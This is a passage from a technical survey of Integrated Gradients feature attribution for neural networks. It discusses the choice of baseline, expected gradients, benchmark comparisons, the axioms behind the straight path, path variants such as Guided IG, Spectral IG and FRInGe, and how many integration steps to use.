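*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes to solve the problem during training. A model that has never learned what "no information at this position" looks like must extrapolate when given a baseline, so the change in its output may be a poor measure of the removed word's influence. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, trains on texts with masked tokens, which makes the mask a familiar input. However, the blends of mask and word that Integrated Gradients evaluates between the baseline and the input remain unfamiliar. A mask also indicates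 that a word is present but hidden, which is different from there being no word. The method also doesn't help models already trained without it.

Users must also choose which tokens the baseline replaces. Sundararajan and colleagues left the start and end markers in place for their translation network, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* keeps the whole prompt template and replaces only the user's text and the picture. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) asked Phi-3 models whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from real use, and explained the difference between the scores of the two answers with a zero baseline and 50 steps. It then set the contributions of its own instructions to zero. If the zero vectors covered the whole prompt, as the description suggests, the baseline contained no question for the model to answer. The contributions of the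 remaining words would then add up to the total change only if the instructions had contributed nothing to it.

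## Alternatives to the zero baseline and how they compare

Researchers have replaced the zero baseline with averages, altered copies of the input, random noise and real examples from the training data. Each alternative represents a "missing" feature differently, so each understates the importance of some features and overstates that of others. Experiments ranking these baselines have produced conflicting results. They used different data and tests, and it isn't clear that the baselines all answer the same question.

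### What each baseline treats as missing

A strip of six pixels can show how the baselines differ. Suppose the first three pixels are black (0) and the last three are bright (0.9), and the model adds up their brightness. Its gradient is 1 for every pixel, so Integrated Gradients gives each pixel an attribution equal to its value minus its baseline value.

| Baseline | Baseline values | Attributions |
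|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Mean brightness of 0.45 | 0.45 throughout | −0.45, −0.45, −0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Maximum distance | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Blur over three neighbouring pixels | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, −0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 |

A mean baseline represents a missing feature by its average value. If the features have been standardised, a zero baseline is a mean baseline. The black pixels now get attributions, but features at their average value get none. The average may also be a value that no real example has. If half of a bank's applicants own their homes (coded 1) and half rent (coded 0), the baseline is 0.5, which matches no applicant.

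*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the Distill article on the missing-feature problem, describes several other baselines for images. The maximum-distance baseline is the image with the largest total absolute difference from the input, within the allowed range of pixel values. Dark pixels become white and bright pixels become black. Every pixel differs from its baseline by at least half the brightness range, so no colour is invisible. However, the result is a stark negative that still shows the object's outline, so it hardly represents a lack of information. Attributions also jump at mid-grey. In the model above, a pixel of 0.49 would get −0.51 and a pixel of 0.51 would get +0.51, although nobody could tell the two apart.

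A blurred copy of the input, an idea the article takes from Fong and Vedaldi, treats fine detail as missing. It biases attribution towards edges. In the strip, only the two pixels beside the boundary between dark and bright get any attribution. Blurring hardly changes the inside of a large plain patch, so the killer whale's black skin would still get little attribution except near its outline. The width of the blur also has to be chosen, and a very wide blur turns the picture into nearly a single average colour.

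A uniform noise baseline gives each pixel a random value from the allowed range, as if a missing pixel could have any value. Some of these fall close to the image's own values by chance, and those pixels get almost no attribution. They appear as specks in the attribution map, and their positions change with each new draw.

The Distill version of the Gaussian baseline adds noise to the input itself. The standard deviation σ controls how much of the image remains, and a small σ leaves almost all of it intact. For the model that adds up brightness, each pixel's attribution is its noise with the sign reversed, whether the pixel is black or bright. Averaging over many draws doesn't help in this case, because the noise and therefore the attributions average out to zero.

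The last candidate is a real example from the training data. This baseline treats a missing feature as one whose value the user doesn't know, and plausible values come from the data. Each baseline is realistic, but it has contents of its own. If the baseline for a photograph of a goldfinch is a photograph of a bus, the attributions reflect removing the bus as well as adding the goldfinch. A single training image is therefore a poor baseline, and people who use training data average over many.

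### Expected gradients

Averaging Integrated Gradients over a distribution of baselines $D$ gives a method that Erion and colleagues named expected gradients. The Distill article writes it as

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, in this case over baselines $x'$ drawn from $D$ and over positions $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Software estimates it from $k$ random draws:

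$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (x_i - x'^{(j)}_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'^{(j)} + \alpha^{(j)}(x - x'^{(j)})\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

For each draw, expected gradients takes a new baseline, picks one random point on the line from it to the input, and computes one gradient there. This takes much less computation than running Integrated Gradients in full for each baseline. A hundred baselines with 50 steps each would need 5,000 gradient computations, while expected gradients can cover 500 different baselines with 500.

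Sampling baselines at random makes the attributions less precise. A form of completeness still holds, in which the attributions add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines, but the estimate needs more gradients than Integrated Gradients to get equally close to its total. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. A second run with a different seed also gives somewhat different scores. The Distill article leaves readers to decide whether making attributions less blind to colour justifies the loss of precision.

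Averaging attributions over many baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. Take a model with one feature, $F(x) = |x - 1|$, and training data in which half the examples have $x = 0$ and half have $x = 2$. The output is 1 for every training example but 0 at the mean, $x = 1$, where there are no examples. For an input of 2, the mean baseline gives the feature an attribution of 1. Expected gradients gives it 0, because the output at 2 is the same as at every training example. Expected gradients is estimated from random draws, though, and each draw contributes −2, 0 or 2, so the typical error is about 0.2 with 50 draws and 0.06 with 500.

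In a linear model, expected gradients and a mean baseline give a feature the same score, which is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. A feature at its average therefore scores zero. Averaging over baselines can credit such a feature only to the extent that the model is nonlinear, so it reduces but doesn't always remove the problem that features equal to a fixed baseline get no credit.

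The choice of $D$ matters too. Uniform and Gaussian noise treat pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. The Distill article suggests that this independence may explain why SmoothGrad, a related method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, produces smooth maps. Independent noise stops the network from relying on a single pixel from a group of similar ones, so the attribution spreads over the group.

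A smooth map that traces the object isn't necessarily right. In the article's example with handwritten digits, the brightness of the top left corner encodes the correct answer. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, drew a convincing outline of the digit. Expected gradients with training-data baselines highlighted the corner, and tests without the corner patch confirmed that the network depended on it. Someone choosing between these maps by eye would probably have picked the edge detector's.

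### Comparisons on photographs

The Distill article compared baselines quantitatively on Inception V4, using 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly. It allowed each baseline 500 samples per image. One test replaced the pixels that had the highest attributions with either a mean value or blurred versions of themselves, then tracked the network's output for the correct class. The faster the output fell, the better the baseline's score.

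Training-data and uniform baselines did better than most of the others on this test. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Uniform noise might benefit in the same way from a test that replaced pixels with uniform noise. The article raises this possibility but does not test it.

A further test replaced a box of pixels around the centre of mass of each attribution map, because a single missing pixel is easy to guess from its neighbours. All the baselines did about equally well on this test, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The test is weak because objects in these photographs tend to be near the middle, as does the centre of mass of random noise.

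The equal budget of 500 samples slightly favors constant baselines, which need fewer samples to converge. This should have worked against the training-data and uniform baselines, so it doesn't explain their good results. The blur and noise settings might explain some of the other differences. The test used only σ = 20 for blur and σ = 1 for Gaussian noise, values the article calls "somewhat arbitrary".

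Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, give a more recent set of figures, from 500 ImageNet photographs and the ResNet18 network. Their score, DiffID, combines two tests. The insertion test adds pixels in order of attribution and measures how strongly the network comes to favour the class, and the deletion test removes them in the same order. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. In the paper's main ImageNet comparison, for instance, Integrated Gradients scored 0.2560 on insertion and 0.0971 on deletion with ResNet18, for a DiffID of 0.1589. The separate test of baselines gave these results:

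| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 |

The two variants differ from ordinary Integrated Gradients in the path they follow from the baseline to the input. Kim and colleagues propose one of them, Spectral Integrated Gradients, and present the table as evidence that it is less sensitive to the baseline. The table supports that, but it also weakens the case for the new method, because changing the baseline alone nearly doubled the score of ordinary Integrated Gradients. With a zero baseline, which the main comparison used for both methods, the spectral variant leads the ordinary method by 0.189. With a blurred baseline the lead is 0.010, and the table has no margins of error to show whether a gap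 that small is meaningful.

The best baseline in the table varies by method. Blur is best for the ordinary method, the mean for the guided one, and zero for the spectral one. Kim and colleagues also describe the zero baseline ambiguously, as both a black image and a zero tensor, which are different images after standardisation.

### Tables and brain recordings

The Distill ranking did not hold for tabular data. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested six kinds of baseline on five datasets with between 11 and 561 features, covering physical activity, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. They used Integrated Gradients as well as DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP, which also compare an input with a reference. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured the drop in the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that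 remains usable when one class is much more common than another.

Haug and colleagues found no universally best baseline. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-average baselines were often competitive, while uniform noise and maximum distance often barely beat a random baseline, if at all. The result for uniform noise contradicts the one on photographs. They suggest that a uniform distribution fits a table's mixed columns poorly, so it produces baselines unlike any real row, and that a maximum-distance baseline may be an outlier. They suspect that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the distribution of the data, but leave a proper test to future work.

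Some of the good results have a simpler explanation. Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features, so a constant baseline of zero would have been much like the training-average baseline. The blurred baseline scored almost the same as the constant one, and they point out that stronger blurring brings the features closer to a single value. Blurring a table is odd because the order of its columns is arbitrary, so they had to blur each row under 1,000 random column orders and average the results. On the fraud data, every baseline did about equally well, so the choice doesn't always matter.

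Haug and colleagues also distinguish static baselines, which are the same for every input, from dynamic ones, which depend on the input. A mean baseline gives every patient the same reference, but a blurred or maximum-distance baseline gives each patient a different one, so two patients with identical blood pressure readings can get different attributions for blood pressure, even when the model is linear.

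The baseline seemed to matter less in a study of electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network to distinguish 70 people with major depression from 70 healthy people. It classified 91% of participants correctly, averaged over five splits of the participants into training and test groups. They explained 4,000 two-second segments with 100 integration steps, using a zero baseline and a Gaussian noise baseline. The noise had the mean and variance of the training data, whereas the Distill version centres the noise on the input.

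Šarčević and Frid compared the resulting rankings of the 19 EEG channels with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They report that tau was "consistently high" across the five folds and that the overlap among the top one, three and five channels varied little. However, they are inconsistent about which baselines they compared, giving zero and Gaussian noise in the methods section but zero and "subject-specific local baselines" in the results section.

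Their agreement also concerns heavily averaged scores. Šarčević and Frid took absolute values, averaged them over the 400 time points in each segment, and then averaged over segments, participants and folds. This hides differences in sign and timing. When they looked at timing, the attributions were too unstable to interpret. The study therefore suggests that a group-level ranking of channels can be robust to a change of baseline, which is a much weaker claim than saying the same of one patient's explanation.

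### A baseline on the decision boundary

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose a rule for choosing one baseline for each input. They argue that a neutral input to a two-class model lies on the decision boundary, where the predicted probability is 0.5. The baseline, they say, should be the closest such point to the input that is also within the range of the real data. Closeness matters because a line from a distant baseline may cross the boundary several times, and the gradients at one crossing may have little to do with those at another.

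Their algorithm for finding such points, Informed Baseline Search, starts at the input and picks a random training example from the class that the model currently rejects. It moves part of the way towards that example, taking larger steps when the probability is far from 0.5, and repeats this until the probability is close enough to 0.5. The user runs the search several times to collect boundary points, then takes the nearest.

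Morasso and colleagues tested the search on synthetic data with two classes: two datasets with two features, one with three, and 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. On the two-feature data, the points it found fell exactly on the boundary that an independent tool, SplineCAM, had computed. In their examples, using the nearest boundary point as the baseline gave only positive attributions, while using a distant one gave a mixture of signs. They treat all-positive attributions as a mark of reliability.

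The signs are weaker evidence than they appear, because they follow from using the nearest boundary point as the baseline. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income minus debt and approves anyone above zero. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 scores 2. The nearest point on the boundary is an income of 2 and a debt of 2, and this baseline gives both features an attribution of +1. A baseline of no income and no debt also lies on the boundary, but it gives +3 for income and −1 for debt. In any linear model, the shortest line to the boundary runs along the gradient, so the nearest point can never produce a negative attribution. Morasso and colleagues therefore advise users to read the average gradient and the change from the baseline separately, since the product of the two no longer shows whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

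The requirement that the baseline resemble real data may also be hard to meet, because a boundary between well-separated classes runs through a region with few examples. The search worked in the experiments, but the proof that it always reaches the boundary is incomplete. It shows that the steps vanish only at the boundary, yet the optional setting that prevents endless loops also shrinks the steps and could stall the search before then. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Integrated Gradients and only synthetic data. Their rule is still a reasonable proposal for two-class problems in which someone wants to know what separates a case from a borderline one.

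### Baselines as questions

Different baselines can give different attributions for the bank's applicant, all of them correct for the same model. The applicant's debt of 1 lowers the score compared with someone who has no income and no debt, but raises it compared with a borderline applicant whose debt is 2. If the average applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 1.5, using that average as the baseline gives −1 for income and +0.5 for debt, which explains why this applicant scores 0.5 below average.

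On this view, an attribution explains why a model gave one output rather than another, and the baseline determines that other output. Sarpong and Commey frame the choice of reference as the question "Compared to what?". In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) see an advantage in an explicit baseline because "it states the question being asked". They credit the idea to Mamalakis and colleagues. A forecaster could sensibly compare today's predicted temperature with the average for the date, with an earlier forecast, or with another run of the same model from slightly different starting conditions.

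This reading also suggests that a removal test may favour a baseline that resembles its replacement values because the two make the same comparison. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured the effect of a mismatch in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The study scored connections inside the network, not input features, but the same logic applies. Dhawan silenced each of 604 classes of connection in turn by replacing its signal with its average over other films. Scores that approximated this replacement ranked the connections almost as the real interventions did, with a rank correlation of 0.872. Scores computed for replacement with zero had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the same interventions.

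The mismatch did much less harm to the scores' ability to separate important connections from unimportant ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the matched scores reached 0.970 and the zero-based ones 0.933. A user who wants only a shortlist may therefore be able to use the wrong baseline, but one who compares the sizes of effects may not. Dhawan's result also shows that not every baseline is acceptable once somebody has fixed the comparison, because an experiment can then show that a set of scores fits it badly.

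The choice of baseline is less arbitrary when it follows from the question the explanation is meant to answer. A rejected applicant who wants to know what kept them from approval has a reason to use a borderline case as the baseline, and a doctor who asks what is unusual about a patient has a reason to use healthy patients. Choosing the baseline before seeing the attributions, and reporting it with them, helps keep users from trying baselines until one gives the answer they want.

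People often use Integrated Gradients without a particular comparison in mind. Someone who runs it with the default settings to learn why a network identified a goldfinch usually isn't asking why the network's output for the photograph differs from its output for a grey rectangle. The software supplied that comparison, and a reader who takes the result as the explanation of the prediction has misunderstood it. Even fewer people probably want to know how a photograph differs from one particular sample of random noise.

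The contrastive reading also doesn't help when a single question has several numerical versions. "Why this image rather than one without detail?" leaves the width of the blur open, and "rather than a typical patient" could mean the average patient or an average over patients, which gave 1 and 0 in the example with $|x - 1|$. If the attributions change substantially between versions that the user regards as equivalent, the differences are arbitrary after all, and it is honest to report several versions.

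Some baselines are also unlike any input the model was trained on. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable model of chaos. In its original units, the system never visits the all-zero state, so attributions relative to zero explain how a prediction differs from one made for an impossible state. They warn that a mean state may be just as unrealistic in a system with many variables.

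Choosing a baseline to suit the question fixes only the endpoints of the path, but the attributions also depend on the route between them. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 3), the straight line from (0, 0) attributes 1.5 of the output of 3 to each variable. If $x_1$ changes first and $x_2$ afterwards, $x_2$ receives all 3, even though the baseline and the question are the same.

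## The straight path and the axioms behind it

For the function $x_1 x_2$, the straight path and the path that changes $x_1$ first split the credit differently, but both satisfy completeness, so completeness cannot justify choosing the straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it with axioms, properties they think a good attribution method should have. Their argument had gaps, which later papers closed by adding more axioms. Other researchers have abandoned the straight path because the blended inputs along it may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

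### Why every path adds up

A path is a curve $\gamma(\alpha)$ that starts at the baseline when $\alpha = 0$ and reaches the input when $\alpha = 1$. The attribution of feature $i$ along it is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

This multiplies the gradient at each point by the feature's rate of change there, so a feature receives attribution only where its value changes. Summed over all features, these products give the rate at which the output changes along the path. Integrating that sum therefore gives the total change, $F(x) - F(x')$, whichever path is taken.

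Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with the function $x_1 x_2$ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, its attribution is the area under the path, and the attribution of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas fill the unit square, so the attributions sum to 1. A path that runs below the diagonal shifts credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and the diagonal gives each variable ½.

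Lerma and Lucas also correct the 2017 condition for completeness, which required only that the function be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ meets that condition, but it has a kink wherever $x_1 = x_2$. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink, so the partial derivatives in the formula don't exist there. They therefore require that the function's steepness be limited and that the function be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

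Software still returns numbers in such a case, but they depend on how the programmer wrote the function. Deep-learning libraries usually set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. If the code computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, all the credit goes to $x_2$, and if it uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$, all of it goes to $x_1$.

### The axioms

Besides completeness, the 2017 argument uses these axioms:

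- Sensitivity(a), which the plain gradient fails on the saturated function: a feature gets a non-zero attribution if it alone differs from the baseline and the output changes.
- Sensitivity(b), also known as dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero. In $F(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1$, this applies to $x_2$.
- Implementation invariance: only the function matters, so a network that computes $2(x_1 + x_2)$ gets the same attributions as one that computes $2x_1 + 2x_2$.
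- Linearity: a weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of their attributions. If income gets 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another, it gets 0.3 in the average of the two.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. In $\mathrm{Sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$, two features that both go from 0 to 1 must share the credit equally.

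Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they did not trust experiments to evaluate attribution methods. If altering an image lowered the network's score, they could not tell whether the method had found the important pixels or the network was reacting to an unnatural picture.

### The 2017 argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. A good method satisfies implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness.
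2. Only path methods satisfy all four.
3. A good method also preserves symmetry.
4. Among single paths, only the straight line preserves symmetry.

Integrated Gradients is then the only single-path method left. Premise 2 comes from an economics theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. Each participant's demand corresponds to a feature, and their share of the cost corresponds to an attribution.

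The proof of premise 4 supposes that a path is not straight. Two features both go from 0 to 1, but one is ahead of the other for part of the way. Sundararajan and colleagues then construct a function that behaves like the product of the two features on this stretch and is flat elsewhere. Swapping the features leaves the function unchanged, so they should get equal credit. But the feature that lags gets more, because it rises while the other is already high.

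### The gaps and the repairs

Premise 2 is too strong, since an average over several paths also satisfies the four axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, also found that Friedman's theorem, which comes from economics, does not carry over directly to neural networks. The theorem concerns costs that never fall when demand rises and shares that are never negative, but a network's output can fall when a feature rises, and its attributions can be negative.

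The four axioms allow a path that doubles back. For $x_1 x_2$, one such path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through (1, 0), returns to (0, 0) through (0, 1), and then repeats the outward journey. The attributions are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They add up to 1 as required, but $x_1$ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

The fix is an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn proved that a method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it averages over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. The proof covers smooth functions and extends to ReLU networks if the paths spend almost no time on kinks.

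Lerma and Lucas found the gap in premise 4. The symmetry axiom does not constrain a method when the two features have different values, so a method can take the straight path where the axiom applies and a curved one elsewhere. Their counterexample adds a bend whose size depends on how much the features differ in the baseline and in the input. For the function $x_1 x_2$, their path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) gives the variables attributions of 0.23 and 0.27, while the straight line gives 0.25 each. They call the construction artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it.

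*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) closes this gap with affine scale invariance. Under this axiom, converting a feature to other units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, must leave the attributions unchanged, as long as the baseline and the model are converted too. If every feature differs from its baseline value, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. Symmetry then applies to every pair of features, so they must all move together along the diagonal. Converting back to the original units turns the diagonal into the straight line.

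Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other three results single out Integrated Gradients without assuming a path, but they need axioms that are easier to dispute. One of these, proportionality, applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features. It requires each feature's attribution relative to a zero baseline to be proportional to the feature's value. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives 16 and 48, which matches the required 1 to 3 ratio. The rule makes sense for investors who put in 1 and 3 dollars, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for a model's features. They also think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

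### Two answers for min(x₁, x₂)

The main alternative to the straight line is an average over many paths. The Shapley–Shubik method does this by changing features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, recording how much each change adds to the output, and averaging the results over every possible order.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The straight path runs through the points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where $x_1$ is always the smaller value. The output therefore equals $x_1$ along the path and does not respond to $x_2$, so Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (1, 0).

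Shapley–Shubik averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change. If $x_1$ changes first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets the full credit of 1. If $x_2$ changes first, $x_1$ gets the full credit. The average is (½, ½).

Both answers are reasonable. At (1, 3), the smaller value, $x_1$, limits the output, so a small increase in $x_2$ would have no effect. But the output would be 0 if either feature were still at its baseline, so both are necessary. The two methods satisfy all the axioms in the 2017 argument, as well as non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

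The requirement to use only one path separates the methods in the repaired theorem, and the case for that requirement is mainly practical. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000! possible pixel orders, and even one order takes 10,000 calls to the network. Integrated Gradients typically needs 20 to 300 calls. The proportionality axiom separates the methods on principle, since Shapley–Shubik gives 19 and 45 for the cubic example, but this is a reason to prefer one method only if the user finds the axiom convincing.

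### Blends unlike any training input

Every intermediate point on the straight path from a black image to a photograph is a darker copy of the photograph, which a network may handle well until the copy is nearly black. Other baselines produce stranger blends. The midpoint between a photograph of a bus and one of a goldfinch looks like a double exposure, and the midpoint between the vectors for a mask token and a word represents neither. Training does little to make the network's gradients sensible at such points.

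Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), studied how these gradients turn into noise. In one photograph, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, but the gradients stayed large. Completeness permits this because positive contributions from some pixels cancel negative ones from others. They also found that gradients at different points on the path were correlated, so a single pixel's contributions did not cancel as they would if its gradient changed sign at random, and irrelevant pixels accumulated substantial scores.

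More integration steps would only measure these scores more accurately. The scores are correct attributions for that path, and calling them noise assumes that the pixels are irrelevant to the prediction. That assumption is usually plausible for scattered specks in the background, but networks sometimes rely on the background.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues let the model influence the path. Their method, Guided Integrated Gradients, tries to avoid moving a pixel while its gradient is large:

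1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only these pixels towards their values in the input, and add each one's gradient times its change to its attribution.
4. Compute the gradient at the new point and repeat until the image is complete.

They compared the maps with human annotations of where the object is, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet photographs and an Inception network, Guided Integrated Gradients scored 0.712, compared with 0.655 for the straight path. On retinal scans it scored 0.619, compared with 0.833 for the straight path and 0.643 for a simple edge detector. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points, called anchors, raised the retinal score to 0.863. A map can score well by covering the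 object, whether or not the network used the rest of the picture. On a test that adds and removes pixels, Kim and colleagues found that Guided Integrated Gradients beat the straight path in six of nine combinations of dataset and network.

An appendix to *Guided Integrated Gradients* proves that the method preserves symmetry, but the paper leaves additivity, which is part of linearity, for further study. A small example shows that linearity fails. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 3), $x_2$ soon has the smaller gradient and moves first, so the attributions are (3, 0). The attributions for $5x_2$ are (0, 15) on any path, so linearity requires (3, 15) for the sum of the two functions. But adding $5x_2$ makes the gradient for $x_2$ large, so $x_1$ moves first and the attributions are (0, 18).

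Affine scale invariance fails too, because the size of a gradient depends on the units. If $x_2$ is a length of 3 centimetres, recording it as 0.03 metres changes the attributions for $x_1 x_2$ from (3, 0) to (0, 3). This matters more for tabular data than for images, where all pixels share a scale.

The explanation can also change abruptly when the input changes slightly. At (1, 1) the two gradients stay equal and each variable gets ½, but at (1, 1.001) $x_1$ gets all of the attribution. The new settings are the fraction of pixels to move and the number of anchors. Each step depends on the one before, so software cannot compute the steps for one image in parallel.

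### Spectral Integrated Gradients

The spectral path of Kim and colleagues depends on the picture and the baseline but not on the model. It introduces broad structure before fine detail:

1. Subtract the baseline from the image, treating each colour channel as a matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write this difference as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures its strength.
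3. Fade the patterns in, strongest first, and add up gradient times change for each pixel along the way.

Pattern $i$ starts to appear at $\alpha = (1 - \omega)(1 - \sigma_i/\sigma_1)$ and reaches full strength after $\alpha$ increases by another $\omega$. With the paper's overlap setting of $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest pattern appears between 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between about 0.6 and 1. Setting $\omega = 1$ restores the straight line.

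In the main comparison, which used black baselines for both methods, the spectral path beat the straight one in all nine combinations of dataset and network and had the best score of any method in seven, while taking only 16% longer. Its lead on ImageNet nearly vanished with a blurred baseline, though. In a pilot study on text, it approached the straight path's performance only when the overlap was large, so the benefit seems specific to images.

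Linearity still holds, since the path for a given image is the same for every model, but symmetry between pixels doesn't. Take an image of four pixels, with values of 1 and 0.5 in the top row and 0 and 0.5 in the bottom row, and a black baseline. After the strongest pattern alone, the two pixels that should end at 0.5 are at 0.59 and 0.14. If the model multiplies these two pixels together, their attributions are about 0.01 and 0.24, although they play identical roles. The form of symmetry that Kim and colleagues prove concerns rotations and reflections of the whole image. The upper of the two pixels also rises above 0.5 before falling back, so the path isn't monotone and non-decreasing positivity is no longer guaranteed.

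### FRInGe

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, replace the baseline as well as the path. They define "no information" by what the model predicts, as equal probability for every class, and look for a route to it:

1. Start at the input and record the predicted probability of each class.
2. Find the shortest route from this prediction to the uniform one. The square roots of the probabilities are a point on a sphere, and the route is an arc of a great circle.
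3. Divide the arc into waypoints.
4. Adjust the image step by step so that its prediction follows the waypoints, while limiting the size of each step and keeping the changes smooth.
5. Integrate the gradients of the class score along the images produced, and reverse the signs so that the attributions run towards the original input.

FRInGe improved most clearly on a test of whether accumulated attribution rises in step with the model's confidence as pixels return to the image. Its average score was higher than those of ten existing methods on five of six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for Integrated Gradients. On ordinary insertion and deletion tests, the best existing method was a path that gradually removes blur, possibly because those tests also blurred the image.

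FRInGe keeps completeness only relative to the image where the procedure stops, and that image's prediction may still be far from uniform. Even then, numerical error made the attributions miss their total by about 1% on ResNet-18 and 42% on ResNet-50. Linearity fails because the path depends on the model, and symmetry is no longer guaranteed because the smoothing depends on each pixel's neighbours. The method took 44 to 319 seconds per image, 5 to 22 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps. A variant that needs less computation considers only the target class against all the others combined.

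| Method | Properties given up | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Integrated Gradients | Linearity; affine scale invariance | Fraction of pixels moved at each step; number of anchors |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | Symmetry between pixels; non-decreasing positivity; affine scale invariance | Overlap, ω |
| FRInGe | Linearity; symmetry between pixels; affine scale invariance; completeness relative to a baseline chosen in advance | Reference prediction; limits on the change in prediction, the change in the image and the step size; damping; two smoothing weights |

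## How many integration steps are enough

For any path, using more integration steps reduces the numerical error in the attributions, but each step requires another gradient computation. Published step counts range from 8 to 30,000. Some models need more steps than others, and researchers test accuracy in different ways, some of which miss large errors.

### From the integral to a sum

Integrated Gradients needs the average of each feature's partial derivative along the path. Let $g_i(\alpha)$ be that derivative at position $\alpha$. To estimate the average, software cuts the path into $m$ pieces of width $1/m$ and computes $g_i$ at one point in each. If the derivative hardly changes within a piece, this value times $1/m$ is close to the piece's share of the integral. Adding up the pieces and multiplying by the feature's change gives

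$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, g_i(\alpha_k)$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Integration rules differ in their points and weights:

- The right-endpoint rule, which Sundararajan and colleagues used, takes $\alpha_k = k/m$ with equal weights. It samples the input but never the baseline.
- The midpoint rule takes $\alpha_k = (k - \tfrac{1}{2})/m$, also with equal weights.
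- The trapezoidal rule averages the right-endpoint estimate and the corresponding left-endpoint one.
- Gauss–Legendre quadrature, Captum's default, uses unequal weights and points that crowd towards both ends of the path. It is exact whenever $g_i$ is a polynomial of degree $2m - 1$ or less.

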